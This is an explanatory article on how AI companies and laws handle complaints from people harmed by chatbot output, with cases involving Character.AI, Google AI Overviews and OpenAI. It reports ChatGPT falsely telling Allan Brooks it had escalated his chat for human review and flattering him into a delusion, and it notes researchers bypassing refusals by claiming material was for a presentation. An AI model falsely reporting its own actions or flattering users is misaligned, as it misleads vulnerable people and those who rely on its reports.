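# Complaint handling and redress for people harmed by AI outputs

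## Who is harmed by AI outputs, and what they can ask for

Complaint handling for AI covers what a company does when someone reports that its system's output harmed them and asks the company to act. The output may be a chatbot's answer, an AI summary shown above search results, a generated picture, or a chatbot persona that imitates a real person. Some complainants are paying customers, while others have never used the product and learn from a stranger or a search alert that it has produced something about them.

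In October 2024 Drew Crecente found that a user of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented personalities, had built a chatbot with the name and yearbook photo of his daughter, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006. Crecente asked the company through its support form to remove the chatbot and got an automated reply with a case number, as Loh reported in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot*. His brother, a former journalist, complained on X the same morning to almost 31,000 followers, and an hour and a half later the company replied there that the chatbot was gone.

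### Complaint, recourse, redress, appeal

A 2026 dispute between Google and two Munich publishers illustrates each term. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had falsely linked the publishers to scams.

A *complaint* is a report to a company that its AI's output caused harm, with a request that the company act on it. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the publishers complained by lawyer's letter and email on 2 February 2026, and again through Google's online form because Google had replied that it could not process the email. The person complaining does not have to be a customer. The definition in *Complaint*, a lexicon entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers dissatisfaction from "any person or organization" who expects a response.

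*Recourse* means the routes open to a harmed person: the company itself, a regulator, a dispute body, a court or the press. The publishers could afford to go to court when Google's own channels failed them. Crecente told Loh that "they have no recourse", referring to people without a public platform or a brother with a background in journalism.

*Redress*, or remedy, is what the harmed person receives. The publishers got a temporary injunction that bars Google from spreading the false claims. According to the United Nations commentary reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 25*, remedy may also include apologies, restitution (putting people back where they were), rehabilitation, compensation, sanctions against the wrongdoer and guarantees that the harm will not recur.

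An *appeal* asks the same body or another one to look again at an existing decision. Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Standards bodies also distinguish complaints from appeals. The definition in ERA's *Complaint*, from the EU's railway agency, covers dissatisfaction "other than appeal". Someone who has only a case number does not yet have a decision to appeal.

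Machine-learning researchers use "recourse" for something else. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, defined it as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that the person controls. Suppose a lender's scoring model *f* turns down an applicant whose details (debts, credit cards, savings) make up the list *x*. The researchers search for the cheapest change *a*, out of the set *A(x)* of changes open to that applicant, that flips the result:

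minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* in *A(x)*

In one hypothetical example, an applicant could get the loan by going from five credit cards to three, or by cutting debt from $3,250 to $1,000. If no such change exists, the applicant has no recourse under the model. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) uses "recourse" in the same sense, with the example of a bank that advises an applicant to raise their income by 10% and ask to borrow 3% less.

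*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestability, which means having enough information to demand that someone revoke a past one. Recourse takes the model as fixed and requires the person to change. That doesn't help someone whom a chatbot has falsely described as a criminal, since the input that brings up the answer is often the person's own name. Contestability fits better because a complaint about an AI output also concerns something that has already happened, though often a sentence or a picture rather than a decision. Both also leave the individual, rather than the institution, to find the error, a drawback Huang and Grote point out.

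### Who complains, and with what proof

How much a person can prove depends a good deal on their relation to the company.

| Relation to the company | Proof the person tends to hold | What would put things right |
|---|---|---|
| Paying user | Chat history, account record, proof of payment | Refund, payment for any loss, a corrected answer |
| Free user | Chat history if logged in; otherwise only their own screenshots | Payment for any loss, a corrected answer |
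| Family member | Whatever is on the relative's device or account, if they can open it | The full record, an explanation, removal, a change that protects others |
| Harmed non-user | A stranger's screenshot or a search alert; rarely the question behind the output | An end to the output for everyone who asks, and a correction to those who saw it |

The categories overlap. Crecente was both a family member and a non-user. He never started a conversation with the persona, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024).

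Harmed non-users have the least evidence, and they also appear least often in records of what happens after harm. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public repository of AI controversies. Affected users began legal action in 84 incidents and affected non-users in 27. These counts can't be converted into rates without knowing how many people in each group were harmed. A language model also did most of the classification, and it agreed with human coders on who had acted only 79% of the time. The study found no incident in which harmed people, users or not, had taken part in redesigning a product or changing a policy.

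The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to run or join complaint channels for any individuals and communities their business may harm, whether or not they are customers. Under the principles, these people do not have to try other routes first.

### Kinds of harm

**False statements.** The Munich summaries drew on a real warning notice, but according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the notice concerned a different company, one that authorities do suspect of illegal practices. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this entity conflation: facts that are true of one party appear in an answer about another. The victim cannot fix the problem at its source, because the source is accurate, but can provide a copy of the answer and some evidence that the claim is untrue. The publishers gave the court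 sworn affidavits that they had no connection to questionable companies, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. To repair the harm, the AI provider has to stop the claim from appearing however the question is worded. If customers have already read the claim, the provider, which alone is in a position to know who they are, also has to correct it or pay for the damage.

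American claimants are further from an answer. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false AI statements. Google failed to get out of the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the suit continue but does not give Starbuck any redress.

**Sexual images and impersonation.** The wrong here is using someone's face or name without consent, so accuracy hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues cite a Massachusetts man whom police arrested for cyberstalking after he used AI tools to make fake nude images and to impersonate the victim through chatbots. A victim often has a copy of the material, which is good proof, but doesn't know who made it. The company's account records may show who did, so it is sensible for a victim to ask the company to remove the material and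 keep the records. The victim may also want some safeguard against anyone making it again.

**Dangerous or wrong advice** harms people when they act on it. Xiao and colleagues note that when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline acknowledged the mistake and promised to update the system. A user in that position has the conversation and perhaps a receipt as evidence. It is harder to show that the advice caused the loss, especially in matters of health, where the person may already have been ill. Money can cover a wasted fare, but if the advice was dangerous, the company also needs to correct the answer and warn others who received it.

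Psychological harm is the type of harm least suited to a complaint form. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI for negligence after her son, who had formed an emotional attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide. In a case like this, there may be no single message to complain about. The evidence is the whole conversation, which is stored on the company's servers and in the dead user's account. Nothing can undo the family's loss, but they can ask for the conversation record, an admission of what went wrong, compensation, and a change in how the product treats other vulnerable people.

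### Why an AI output is not like a post

Social media companies built their complaint systems around posts. Someone reports a post's address, and a moderator looks at the same content the complainant saw. If the moderator removes the post, it is gone for everyone. The law has followed the same pattern. UTS explains that EU rules protect a platform that passively carries other people's material, unless someone has notified it of an obvious violation and it has failed to act. The Crecente persona was similar to a post because it was a page that a user had made and the company could delete.

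A generated answer often has no fixed web address. The claims in the Munich case appeared for certain searches that included the word "scam", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, so a reviewer who searched only for the publisher's name might have seen nothing wrong. The court had to forbid specific statements, where it might otherwise have ordered a page removed. The published judgment, LG München I (2026), lists them: that the company lures customers into subscription traps, that it keeps demanding money from people who have paid, and that it changes its name and web address to make itself harder to trace.

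The same question can also produce a false answer one day and a correct one the next, because chatbots usually choose each word partly by chance. A support worker may, in good faith, retype the question, see an accurate reply and close the ticket. This leaves the fault unfixed and makes the complainant look unreliable.

Chatbot answers are also usually private. Thousands of people can see a defamatory post and report it, whereas a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, who may believe it and have no reason to tell the person it describes. Because the fault lies in the system rather than in a single answer, other people can encounter it too. Xiao and colleagues make this point about content removal in general, which stops a specific harm but leaves the design flaw in place, so similar harms may return elsewhere.

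The last difference is that an AI output may count as the company's own words. Google argued in Munich that it had not adopted the third-party content in the summaries as its own, but the court held that the Overview was distinct content attributable to Google, as Connor reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). This is one injunction, and a temporary one according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), although by October Forrester had counted a second German court that took the same side. If the view holds, a company that handles such a complaint is judging its own conduct rather than a dispute between two users. Under the UN principles, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone, so it should seek agreement with the complainant or hand the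 decision to an independent third party.

A search engine cannot investigate every website it links to, but it can more easily check a summary it wrote itself. According to PPC Land, the Munich judges found that Google could check its summary against its source pages without contacting anyone.

### What a company can change

A *model* is the part of an AI system that has learned from examples. It is a very large collection of numbers, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text or images well. It does not contain a file on each person that an employee could open and correct. A false claim about someone comes from the numbers as a whole, sometimes combined with web pages that the system fetches when a user asks a question.

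An *output filter* is a rule outside the model that blocks certain answers without changing the model. The blocklists that Character.AI told Loh it uses against impersonation work similarly. Filters are quick to add but crude. Blocking a name also blocks true answers about that person and everyone else with the same name, and a filter on a phrase misses paraphrases.

*Retraining* changes the model's parameters, either by further training on corrected examples or by building a new model. It can correct the fault even in wordings that nobody has complained about. But it costs more, takes longer, and can worsen answers that were fine before. The developer has to ask the model many questions to check that the fault is gone, because inspecting the parameters cannot confirm it. A later model may learn the same falsehood.

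Harmed people seldom get thorough redress. In the incidents Xiao and colleagues studied, those responsible made a public statement in 51% of cases. They changed the system's design in about 11% and removed content or recalled a product in about 11%, and they compensated someone in 6%. The study's main figure for remedy, 15%, is higher than the compensation rate because it includes penalties such as fines, which generally go to the state.

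Even these modest rates mostly describe publicized cases. AIAAIC draws mainly on news coverage and other public sources, so it has little on complaints that stay between one person and a support desk. Crecente's experience is a single case, so it does not show whether publicity made the difference or the support queue was simply slower. People can also get results through the courts, as the Munich injunction shows, but few can hire lawyers over a chatbot's answer. The remaining question is which evidence shows how companies can handle complaints fairly without publicity, both in what the person receives and in how the company reaches its decision.

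## What AI developers and the law promise on paper

Written policies and statutes, the easiest evidence to collect about complaint handling, set out which channels exist, who may use them and how long a company has to answer. OpenAI and Google each run several channels, and what a complainant can expect depends on which one they choose.

### What the companies offer

| Channel | Can a non-user use it? | Stated time limit | Reply and appeal |
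|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: thumbs-down button in ChatGPT | Only with the chat open | None | No promise of a reply |
| OpenAI: web form for reporting content | Yes | UK target of 10 business days | Acknowledgement; appeals only for people whose own content or activity OpenAI acted against |
| OpenAI: request to remove personal data | Yes, with proof of identity and links to chats | None | Case-by-case review, then the data protection regulator |
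| Google: Gemini feedback and problem reports | No, users must sign in | None | No promise of a reply |
| Google: legal or privacy request | Yes, through the Help Centre | None | Some people can appeal, usually within six months |

The removal request suits a harmed non-user best. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people without an account can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. But they have to send links to the specific chats, which someone who learned of a false answer from a stranger's screenshot doesn't have.

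When assessing a complaint, OpenAI weighs nine factors, among them the person's role in public life, the age of the information and the public interest. It judges accuracy from what the complainant sends, because it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A court decision helps, but a person ChatGPT has accused of an invented crime may have no document proving it never happened.

OpenAI makes a vaguer commitment to American users. In its *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, the company says it will consider requests to correct false output in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". But a company can nearly always add an output filter, so technical difficulty is a poor reason for doing nothing.

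For other harms, OpenAI's help pages tell users to press the thumbs-down button and choose "Safety or Legal concern". Anyone else can use OpenAI's *Report Content* web form, which asks for web addresses, and the company promises to acknowledge the report. If OpenAI acts, it notifies the content's owner, and in *Transparency & content moderation* it says it will also notify the reporter "as appropriate". British users can expect a review within about 10 business days, but according to OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, the company follows up only if it needs more information or has something to add. A complainant who hears nothing therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem, rejected the report or never read it.

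OpenAI's moderation appeals are for people whose content or activity it has penalised. It describes a right of appeal for a user it bans for harassing someone, but not for the person harassed. People can also appeal by email if OpenAI refuses a privacy request, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

Google also separates feedback from legal claims. According to *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, only signed-in users can rate an answer or report a problem, and another button, "Report legal issue", starts a formal request. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that people with rights under laws such as the EU's may ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. It adds that false information about people "doesn't represent Google's views", which is similar to the position the Munich court rejected for AI Overviews.

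Some people whose legal requests fail can appeal, and Google tells them so with the decision. In the EU they get one appeal for each report, according to Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options*. Google usually removes content everywhere if it breaks the company's own rules, but only in the country concerned if it breaks a local law. A successful request about a defamatory answer could therefore remove it in Germany but leave it available in Austria.

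Smaller services are no clearer. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools and found that they usually lacked specifics on how users could report problems or appeal. Character.AI has a support form, which gave Drew Crecente a case number. Anthropic publishes a table of account appeal outcomes, according to No AI Lockout, a campaign site about account bans. The table is useful to people who have lost access to Claude but does not cover people harmed by what Claude wrote.

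### What the published numbers cover

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests from users worldwide in 2024. OpenAI refused 1,066 of them, or 1.4%, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. These figures don't show how well it handles complaints about ChatGPT's answers, because it does not separate them from requests to change account details, such as a misspelt name. One reason it gives for refusals is that it could not verify the account, which suggests that many requests were about account details.

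OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers reports of illegal content in ChatGPT as well as in its search feature, and gives median handling times. The figures for broad categories can mislead because OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians and ignores how many reports each subcategory contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of 200 hours, and two others had five reports each with a median of two hours, the category's figure would be two hours, even though at least half of the 1,000 reports took 200 hours or more.

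The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for user data and the 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation that OpenAI made in the first half of 2026, rather than complaints about harm from AI outputs.

### An audit of four developers

In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, published in the Canadian policy series Balsillie Papers, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compared what OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek tell the public with what their chatbots answer. They searched each company's website for six things, including its policy on self-harm and the name of whoever is accountable for irresponsible behaviour. They read the technical documents for any account of risks to individual users. Then they asked an older and a newer model from each company the same five questions, on subjects such as abusive input and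 the use of personal data.

None of the four companies, Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, named a person at staff, management or board level who was accountable for responsible AI. Their technical documents contained little about protecting individual users, and the researchers found no link between these documents and the terms of use. Google and OpenAI did more for user rights and welfare than xAI or DeepSeek, though the researchers could not assess whether their measures worked.

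The chatbots gave fuller answers than the documents, but those answers are weak evidence, as Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge. A chatbot has no reliable access to its maker's policies. GPT-4o told them that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5 told them that users must opt out. Aaronson and Moreno also conclude that developers respond to user concerns, because newer models described more specific safety protocols. Those descriptions may show that training has changed how the models talk about safety, but they can't show how developers handle complaints.

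The finding about accountability is better supported, if read narrowly. OpenAI publishes addresses where people can write to its data protection officer and its trust and safety team, but no named person must answer for the result. Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments require each firm to set up a portal and appoint someone responsible for responding to documented concerns.

### Data protection rights in the EU

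The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the most complete set of written rights. It covers any information about an identifiable living person, whether or not they are a customer. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay". Article 17 lets them demand erasure in certain cases, such as when the company processed the data unlawfully, but makes an exception for freedom of expression.

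Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the company has one month to tell the person what it has done about their request. It can take up to two further months for complex or numerous requests, but must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within one month and tell the person that they can complain to the regulator or go to court. Complaints to the regulator are normally free, and under Article 78 a person can take the regulator to court if it gives no update on the complaint for three months.

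The GDPR limits how long OpenAI and Google can take to reply to a complaint, whether or not their help pages mention the limits. Complainants who rely on those pages may not know when to escalate. The GDPR does not specify how much a correction must cover, so a company could reply on time and filter one false sentence but leave paraphrases of it unfiltered.

The regulation also does not protect companies, so the Munich publishers could not have used it to correct claims about their businesses. It does not protect the dead either. EU countries may pass their own rules on this, so a European parent in Crecente's position would depend on national law.

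### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a paper on governments' own use of AI, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish a duty that binds an institution from a right that the affected person can invoke. They found that North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people affected by AI but gives those people no enforceable right to be notified. The same distinction is useful for reading the EU's AI Act.

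Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows anyone who believes a company has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The authority must take complaints into account in its work. The Act sets no deadline for handling them and does not entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, in areas such as hiring, credit or welfare benefits. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article sets no deadline for the explanation and gives no right to have the decision changed. It also doesn't cover people defamed by a chatbot, because a false answer to a stranger's question is not a decision of this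 kind. Companies can do more than the law requires. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that prompts developers of high-risk systems to set up procedures for responding to complaints.

Copyright holders have a better route. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to name a contact point, let rights holders complain electronically if the company breaks its copyright commitments, and handle complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, Meta declined in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

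No chapter gives people whom a model has defamed or hurt the same way to complain. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to tell the EU's AI Office about a death linked to a model within ten days of learning of it, but the chapter sets no deadline for telling the family.

### Two American laws

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, has the shortest deadline. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a valid request. The law covers real photographs and realistic AI fakes. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Google's *Legal Help Center* lists a page on the law.

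The law's main weakness for AI complaints is that it mostly concerns sites that host users' content. It plainly covers a fake that someone posts on social media, but it may not cover one that a chatbot produces in a private conversation, and it does not require the developer to stop its system from making another. Victims cannot sue a platform for missing the deadline. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law.

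California's SB 243 has roughly the opposite design. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots, which offer something like friendship or romance, have had to maintain and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But the law does not require operators to accept complaints or answer them by a deadline, so a worried parent has no statutory way to make the company review a conversation before an injury occurs.

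### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT now falls under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal and harmful content online. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold for this designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

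ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does little for individual complainants. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the new duties as risk assessment, mitigation, independent audits, data access for researchers, and transparency reports. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat that does not necessarily search the web, and that the Commission has not settled whether to designate the chat function in its own right. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks as a system related to search.

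The DSA's rights for individuals depend on the kind of service a company runs. Under Article 16, services that host other people's content must let anyone report illegal material, acknowledge the report and announce a decision "without undue delay". Article 20 adds an internal appeal, open for at least six months, and Article 21 adds independent dispute bodies. But both articles apply to online platforms that spread users' content to the public, and search engines are a separate category. OpenAI explained in its 2025 letter that it offers Article 20 appeals against "certain moderation decisions", which fits the parts of its business where users publish content, such as custom chatbots.

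Appeals Centre Europe explains that people can also complain about any of these services to their national regulator, though the DSA does not set a deadline for the regulator. EU users can contact OpenAI directly through an AI chat interface or an American toll-free number. The chat interface would not be enough by itself, because Article 12 of the DSA requires a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools.

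### Which harms have a deadline

| Harm | Rule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image shared without consent | Take It Down Act (US) | 48 hours to remove it |
| False statement about a living person | GDPR (EU) | One month to reply, three in complex cases |
| Breach of copyright commitments | EU code of practice | "Reasonable time" |
| Unfair decision made with high-risk AI | AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | None |
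| Self-harm after talking to a companion chatbot | SB 243 (California) | None for complaints, but a right to sue |
| Dangerous or wrong advice | None of these laws | None |

The deadlines do not depend on how badly someone is hurt. In the EU, a developer has one month to respond to a complaint about a wrong date of birth in a chatbot's answer, but no deadline for a complaint about advice that put someone in hospital. The injured user can still request their own chat record under Article 15 of the GDPR, which the developer must provide within the same month and which may be the best evidence they can get. The family of a user who has died cannot use Article 15. Neither American law covers false statements, so neither sets a deadline when a chatbot falsely calls an American a criminal.

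### Whether anyone answers

Policies and laws show what a company has undertaken to do, but it takes a test or a case to find out whether the company does it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes one such test in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. In September 2025 its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They sometimes got past the chatbot's reluctance by saying the material was for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's form for EU users.

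Within two weeks, OpenAI had replied to only one of the 20 reports, seven days after the researchers sent it. The reply did not identify which answer it concerned and offered no next step. By contrast, OpenAI's published average for privacy requests in 2024 was under three days. The test involved one invented user and one batch of reports, almost a year before the DSA designation, so OpenAI may do better now. It may also have acted on some of the other 19 reports without replying, but a real 13-year-old would have had no way of knowing.

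## What happened when harmed people complained

The 13-year-old in Dublin who reported 20 harmful answers to OpenAI was fictional. Drew Crecente and Allan Brooks, who are real people, both told reporters what they had asked for and what response they received.

### Drew Crecente and Character.AI

On 2 October 2024, a Google alert led Crecente to a chatbot with the name and photo of his murdered daughter, Jennifer. A counter on its page showed at least 69 chats, according to Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024). The page wrongly described Jennifer as a video game journalist. Her uncle Brian founded a games news site, and Crecente told The Washington Post that an AI-written biography may have caused the error.

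Crecente asked Character.AI to remove the chatbot and keep its records of who had made it. He also wanted the company to stop anyone from making another with Jennifer's name or likeness. The company's public reply to Brian's post on X addressed only the removal, citing its impersonation rules.

When Business Insider published its story, Drew had received only his case number and had heard nothing about the records or future copies. He thought the company owed him an apology. A spokesperson told the reporter that the company "will examine whether further action is warranted".

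The company told The Washington Post that it had acted "when notified", so it is unclear whether Drew's message or Brian's post prompted the deletion. The company's different responses to Crecente's requests are more informative than the timing. It deleted the page the same morning, which takes little work. Preventing copies takes continuing work, and neither the private complaint nor the public one got an answer about that.

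Character.AI could not have put every private person on its blocklists in advance, but a company can add a name once a relative complains. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told The Washington Post that Character.AI was wrong to wait for hurt people to report what its rules already banned. In March 2025 Megan Garcia's lawyers found chatbots on the site that imitated her dead son, even though she was already suing the company.

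### Allan Brooks and OpenAI

In May 2025, Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about pi. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot persuaded him that he had invented a form of mathematics that could break encryption, and urged him to warn security agencies. On 24 May he described the idea neutrally to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to zero, according to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026).

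Brooks first tried to complain inside the chat. ChatGPT answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

ChatGPT told Brooks that it could send their conversation to a human reviewer, but it had no means of doing so, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. reallyducksoup's *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) quotes Adler's published analysis at length. Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025) reports that the chatbot was so insistent that Adler asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature, and the company confirmed that it had not.

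Falsely confirming receipt of a complaint is a serious fault in a complaint system, because someone who believes a human already has the complaint may never send it. Adler mentions that another user, who died in a confrontation with police that April, believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team himself. He reported severe psychological harm, offered full transcripts and warned that other people might be less lucky. After some automated messages, he got a reply that explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked for the trust and safety or legal team and wrote that "a canned personalization response is not acceptable". The next reply explained in general terms why chatbots make things up and advised him to press the thumbs-down button.

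Milton reports that a support worker eventually wrote to Brooks that the case went beyond ordinary errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Brooks received this private acknowledgement, signed without a surname, before any newspaper had told his story. Milton's account mentions no remedy in the email, and Brooks decided to sue when he read it.

OpenAI could easily have checked Brooks's complaint. Adler ran automated classifiers, which OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers, on more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages. They flagged about 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for flattering Brooks as unique. These scores don't prove that the chatbot caused the delusion, but a support worker would have seen from them within minutes that the complaint was not about settings. In Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into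 Psychosis*, Adler calls OpenAI's handling of the complaint evidence that "there's a long way to go".

### What the companies changed later

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who described extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, according to a New York Times investigation that reallyducksoup also quotes. Altman passed the emails to colleagues, and the company's strategy chief said this was how the company became aware of the behaviour.

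In late April an update made ChatGPT even more flattering, and users mocked it online. Altman replied to one of them on X, "Yeah it glazes too much. Will fix". OpenAI withdrew the update. Brooks's conversation about pi began about a week later, so the withdrawal had not fixed the problem.

OpenAI made more changes after Brooks told his story to The New York Times in the summer of 2025. In August it released GPT-5, a less flattering model. The company also added reminders to take breaks, began searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and let parents receive alerts, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI says that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsuitable replies to distressed users by 65% to 80%. The company took these measurements itself, and Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined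 to publish findings that make them look good, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

Brooks had asked OpenAI to protect other users, and the later changes partly do that, but nothing shows that his complaint prompted them. A model released in August was probably in development before he wrote, and other users were by then reporting similar episodes. When Nolan asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and listed improvements it had made.

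Character.AI also made a large change in October 2025, a year after Crecente's complaint, when it barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots. Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to mounting lawsuits and pressure from regulators.

### What larger collections show

Xiao and colleagues, who found that harmed people rarely get compensation, sorted the responses to 1,060 incidents into four goals. They found some acknowledgement of the harm in 54% of incidents and some attempt to establish responsibility, such as an investigation or lawsuit, in 47%. They found reform, which includes redesigns, removals and new policies, in 28%, and remedy in 15%.

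The 15% rate does not measure how often complainants succeed, because many of the incidents involved no complaint to a company. In one, a Swedish regulator fined the police for using facial recognition without authorisation. Regulators imposed 101 of the 114 sets of penalties that Xiao and colleagues counted. AI companies provided the compensation in 53 of the 65 incidents where there was any, sometimes under legal pressure and sometimes by choice. The people harmed usually had little say in the amount or in who received it.

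The percentages may also be too low. Before a language model coded the full set, the researchers read the incidents themselves and identified 671 (63%) that had led to a tangible result, such as a refund, a redesign, a policy change or an investigation with consequences. Part of the gap arises because investigations count towards responsibility rather than remedy or reform. The model may also have missed some remedies and reforms.

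Public outcry appeared in only 95 incidents (9%), so most of the responses followed something else, such as a news report or an official inquiry. Publicity often failed to bring change in these data. After the news organisation ProPublica exposed a system that McKinsey had built to predict violence at New York's Rikers Island jail, the jail kept using it.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied fewer cases in more depth in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They gathered 87 candidates from an incident database, earlier research and the news, and kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher wrote a timeline of each dispute, and two others each checked half of the timelines. The first researcher and the checker disagreed on 12 of the 43, mostly because the checker had found documents the first researcher had missed.

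Organisations responded in six ways. They denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted people's ability to challenge them, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made partial concessions and delayed. Some gave way, but often only in part or for a time. Pi and colleagues attribute the differences to five factors:

- whether the harm was tangible and clearly traceable to the system;
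- whether the complainants had allies and public attention;
- what giving way would cost the organisation, and whether it had an alternative;
- whether anyone could enforce a ruling;
- how the complainants framed the problem.

Attention is only one of the five, and Pi and colleagues found that several usually had to be present together. British students had most of them in August 2020, when the government used an algorithm to set school-leaving grades after cancelling exams. The harm was documented as a written grade, the protests were widely reported, and teachers had already supplied predicted grades that could replace the algorithm's. The government dropped the algorithm within four days. By contrast, European regulators fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for breaking the GDPR, but the company has no office or assets in the EU and has not complied.

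The same factors fit the Crecente and Brooks cases. Anyone could see that the chatbot used Jennifer Crecente's name and photo, and the company lost nothing by deleting it. Brooks's harm was a state of mind that built up over thousands of messages, and the remedy he wanted was a change to ChatGPT itself.

Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact disputes and searched the database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", so almost every case in the study had some publicity. Some well-publicised complaints still failed, so publicity is not enough. The study includes too few people who complained quietly to show that publicity is necessary.

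### Harms and remedies outside the press

News reports can miss how a company treats most people who complain. Suppose that 1,000 people complain to each of two companies, and one resolves 900 complaints privately while the other ignores all 1,000. In each case, ten unhappy people go to the press, and the company then helps six of them. A collection built from news reports would show ten complaints and six remedies after publicity for both companies.

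Collections based on press reports can make companies look worse than they are, because satisfied complainants have little reason to contact reporters and settlements may require silence. They can also make companies look better, because reporters hear of only some harms and usually ask the company for comment before publishing. Those requests may partly explain why a statement by those responsible is the most common response in Xiao and colleagues' data.

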